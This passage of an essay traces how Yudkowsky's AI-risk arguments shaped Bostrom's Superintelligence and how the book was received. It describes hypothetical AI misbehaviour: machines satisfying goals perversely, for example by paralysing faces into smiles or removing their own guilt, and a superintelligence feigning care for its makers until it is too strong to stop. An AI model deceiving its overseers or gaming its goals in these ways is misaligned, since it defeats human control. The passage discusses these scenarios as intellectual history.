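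Goertzel admitted that this account was not quite fair to Bostrom, who had contributed many detailed ideas. It is also hard to say who influenced whom, because Bostrom had been publishing on superintelligence since 1998.

Bostrom thanked Yudkowsky for extensive discussions, in an alphabetical list of sixty people, and named Muehlhauser among those who had given especially detailed comments. He cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter when discussing how much faster a computer could run than a brain, and gave a section to coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. He also wrote that his influences were too many to document fully. Readers could tell that Yudkowsky had contributed, but not how much.

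### From smiley faces to frozen smiles

One example shows what happened to an argument on its way into the book. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building machines that felt unconditional love for people. Programmers would train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then use that recognition to reward more powerful ones.

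In his Oxford chapter, Yudkowsky asked what such a machine would do once it was much cleverer than its makers. A program trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. While the machine was weak, it could earn its reward only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well. Once it could build anything, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He compared this to a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It classified all the researchers' photographs correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

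Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, programs would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that pictures of smiley faces would certainly not fool them. Yudkowsky told readers of the chapter where to find this reply. He also quoted it in *Magical Categories*, an essay on Overcoming Bias, including Hibbard's complaint that Yudkowsky preferred "drama over reason".

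Bostrom's version is a series of goals, each of which seems to repair or improve on an earlier one.

| Goal given to the machine | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Make people smile | Paralyses their faces into permanent smiles |
| Make people smile without interfering directly with their facial muscles | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| Make people happy | Puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains |
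| Avoid a guilty conscience | Removes the part of itself that produces guilt |

Bostrom called this "perverse instantiation", meaning the satisfaction of a goal's wording in a way that violates its makers' intentions. His machine correctly identifies smiles, because the faces are human and really are smiling. Better recognition would not prevent this, so Hibbard's objection to the earlier version does not apply here.

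Most of Bostrom's examples already existed in Yudkowsky's circle. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a machine that rewrites its programmers' brains to make them completely satisfied with its code. Bostrom remarks that electrodes are an inefficient way to maximise pleasure, and that it would be better to run digital copies of people through the same minute of bliss for ever, which is close to the example Muehlhauser gave in 2011. Bostrom named the problem and put the examples in an order that lets a reader who proposes a better goal see how the last few repairs failed, which gives her some reason to suspect that hers will fail too.

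Both writers considered the objection that a superintelligence would surely know what people had meant. Yudkowsky replied that programmers do not hand the code to the AI for its approval, because "the code is the AI". Bostrom accepted that the machine might understand what people meant, but argued that it would still pursue its own goal and would have a reason to pretend to care about its makers' intentions until it was too strong for them to stop. This made the argument more alarming, although Bostrom also said that more promising ways of getting a machine to do what people meant might exist, and returned to them later in the book.

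### An equation for the intelligence explosion

Bostrom changed the argument about self-improvement in a similar way. Yudkowsky's chapter compares a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each splitting atom could cause others to split. The multiplier works like the k he described to Horgan, but his figures here show how much a small difference matters near 1. At 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of about 1,700 improvements before the process dies out, while at 1.0006 there is no limit.

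Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" that people and the system apply to improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If the system does all the work itself (so O equals I) and R stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls as I rises, growth is even faster. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system doubles in ability every 18 months while people do the work. Once it contributes as much as they do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months the formula gives infinite intelligence. Bostrom noted that physical limits would take effect before then.

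Nobody had measured either Yudkowsky's multiplier or Bostrom's R, so neither calculation is a forecast. But Bostrom's equation makes disagreements easier to state. In Bostrom's terms, Hanson had expected recalcitrance to stay high and most of the optimization power to come from outside any one system, a view compatible with the equation. Bostrom thought a slow transition less likely than a fast or moderate one, but did not rule it out.

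### Reviews and endorsements

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September. It reached number 17 on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for August. The Financial Times found some of the language opaque but was convinced that society should start thinking about the problem. The Guardian's reviewer pointed out that experts in the 1960s had expected machines to overtake people, but still thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility. The Economist considered much of the book speculation built on plausible conjecture, but thought the book valuable. A reviewer in the journal Philosophy judged it more realistic than Kurzweil's book.

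In August 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Gates said the following March that he would highly recommend Bostrom's book, and Altman called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. Brundage (2015) reports in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, that Musk gave $10 million for research on making AI safe and beneficial, including $1.5 million for a new centre under Bostrom. By comparison, Yudkowsky's institute sought to raise $200,000 in the summer of 2013.

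Some of these endorsements were less independent than they look. Bostrom lists Musk among the people he had talked to at length, along with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Stuart Russell and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, both of whom reportedly thought the book important. Gates and Altman are not on the list. Gates's endorsement comes closest to the kind Karnofsky had wanted, though Gates was recommending the book as a whole, and Brundage complained that commentators often misrepresented what Bostrom and his endorsers believed.

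### Ideas without their author

Many of Bostrom's readers felt no devotion to Yudkowsky, and some had probably never heard of him. If they found the argument convincing, it was not because of his personal authority, which counts against the view that the ideas were only ever a creed that depended on him.

It does not show why Yudkowsky's own early supporters had believed them. Goertzel recalls that in the institute's first years Yudkowsky achieved "an almost transhuman status in the minds of many" enthusiasts, and that he often heard people say Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to make AI friendly. This recollection closely matches Weber's idea of recognition because it is about followers, unlike Goertzel's story about the young Yudkowsky's opinion of himself. Goertzel was a rival with his own AI design, remembering casual conversations more than ten years later, but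 he was there, and he also wrote that he often found Yudkowsky's perspective delightful. He thought that by 2015 people around the institute no longer expected Yudkowsky to produce a working design by himself, and hoped that a community of researchers would make his ideas rigorous. The same argument could evidently attract both people who revered Yudkowsky and people who had only read Bostrom.

Bostrom's readers may also have exchanged one authority for another. Someone who would have ignored a self-taught blogger may have believed a professor because he was at Oxford, which is closer to deferring to Weber's charisma of office than to weighing the argument. Kurzweil's case suggests that standing was not enough, since reviewers doubted him in 2005 despite his reputation. But he made a different claim, attached dates to it, and wrote in a much more excited style.

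A reader could also find a warning about powerful machines more plausible in 2014 than in 2005, whoever had written it. Neural networks began to improve very quickly around 2012, and Google bought DeepMind a few months before *Superintelligence* came out. Progress then went faster than Bostrom foresaw. He wrote that if programs for the board game Go kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the human champion in about a decade, but DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

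Bostrom also already had an audience. Members of Yudkowsky's circle had discussed the manuscript with him, and many LessWrong readers were ready to buy and recommend it. A cleaner test would have required publishing the same text under each man's name in the same year, for readers who knew neither man. Nobody ran such a test, so the comparison shows that the ideas could spread without Yudkowsky's name, but not how much of their success was due to Bostrom's Oxford affiliation, the prose or progress in machine learning.

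Later academics often associated AI safety with the professors involved in it. Describing the field to other researchers in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) named Russell and Bostrom as its high-profile endorsers. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted Bostrom's book as a guide for newcomers. In *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, a reference page he wrote with others, he described the book as the only one that introduced the basics of the theory.
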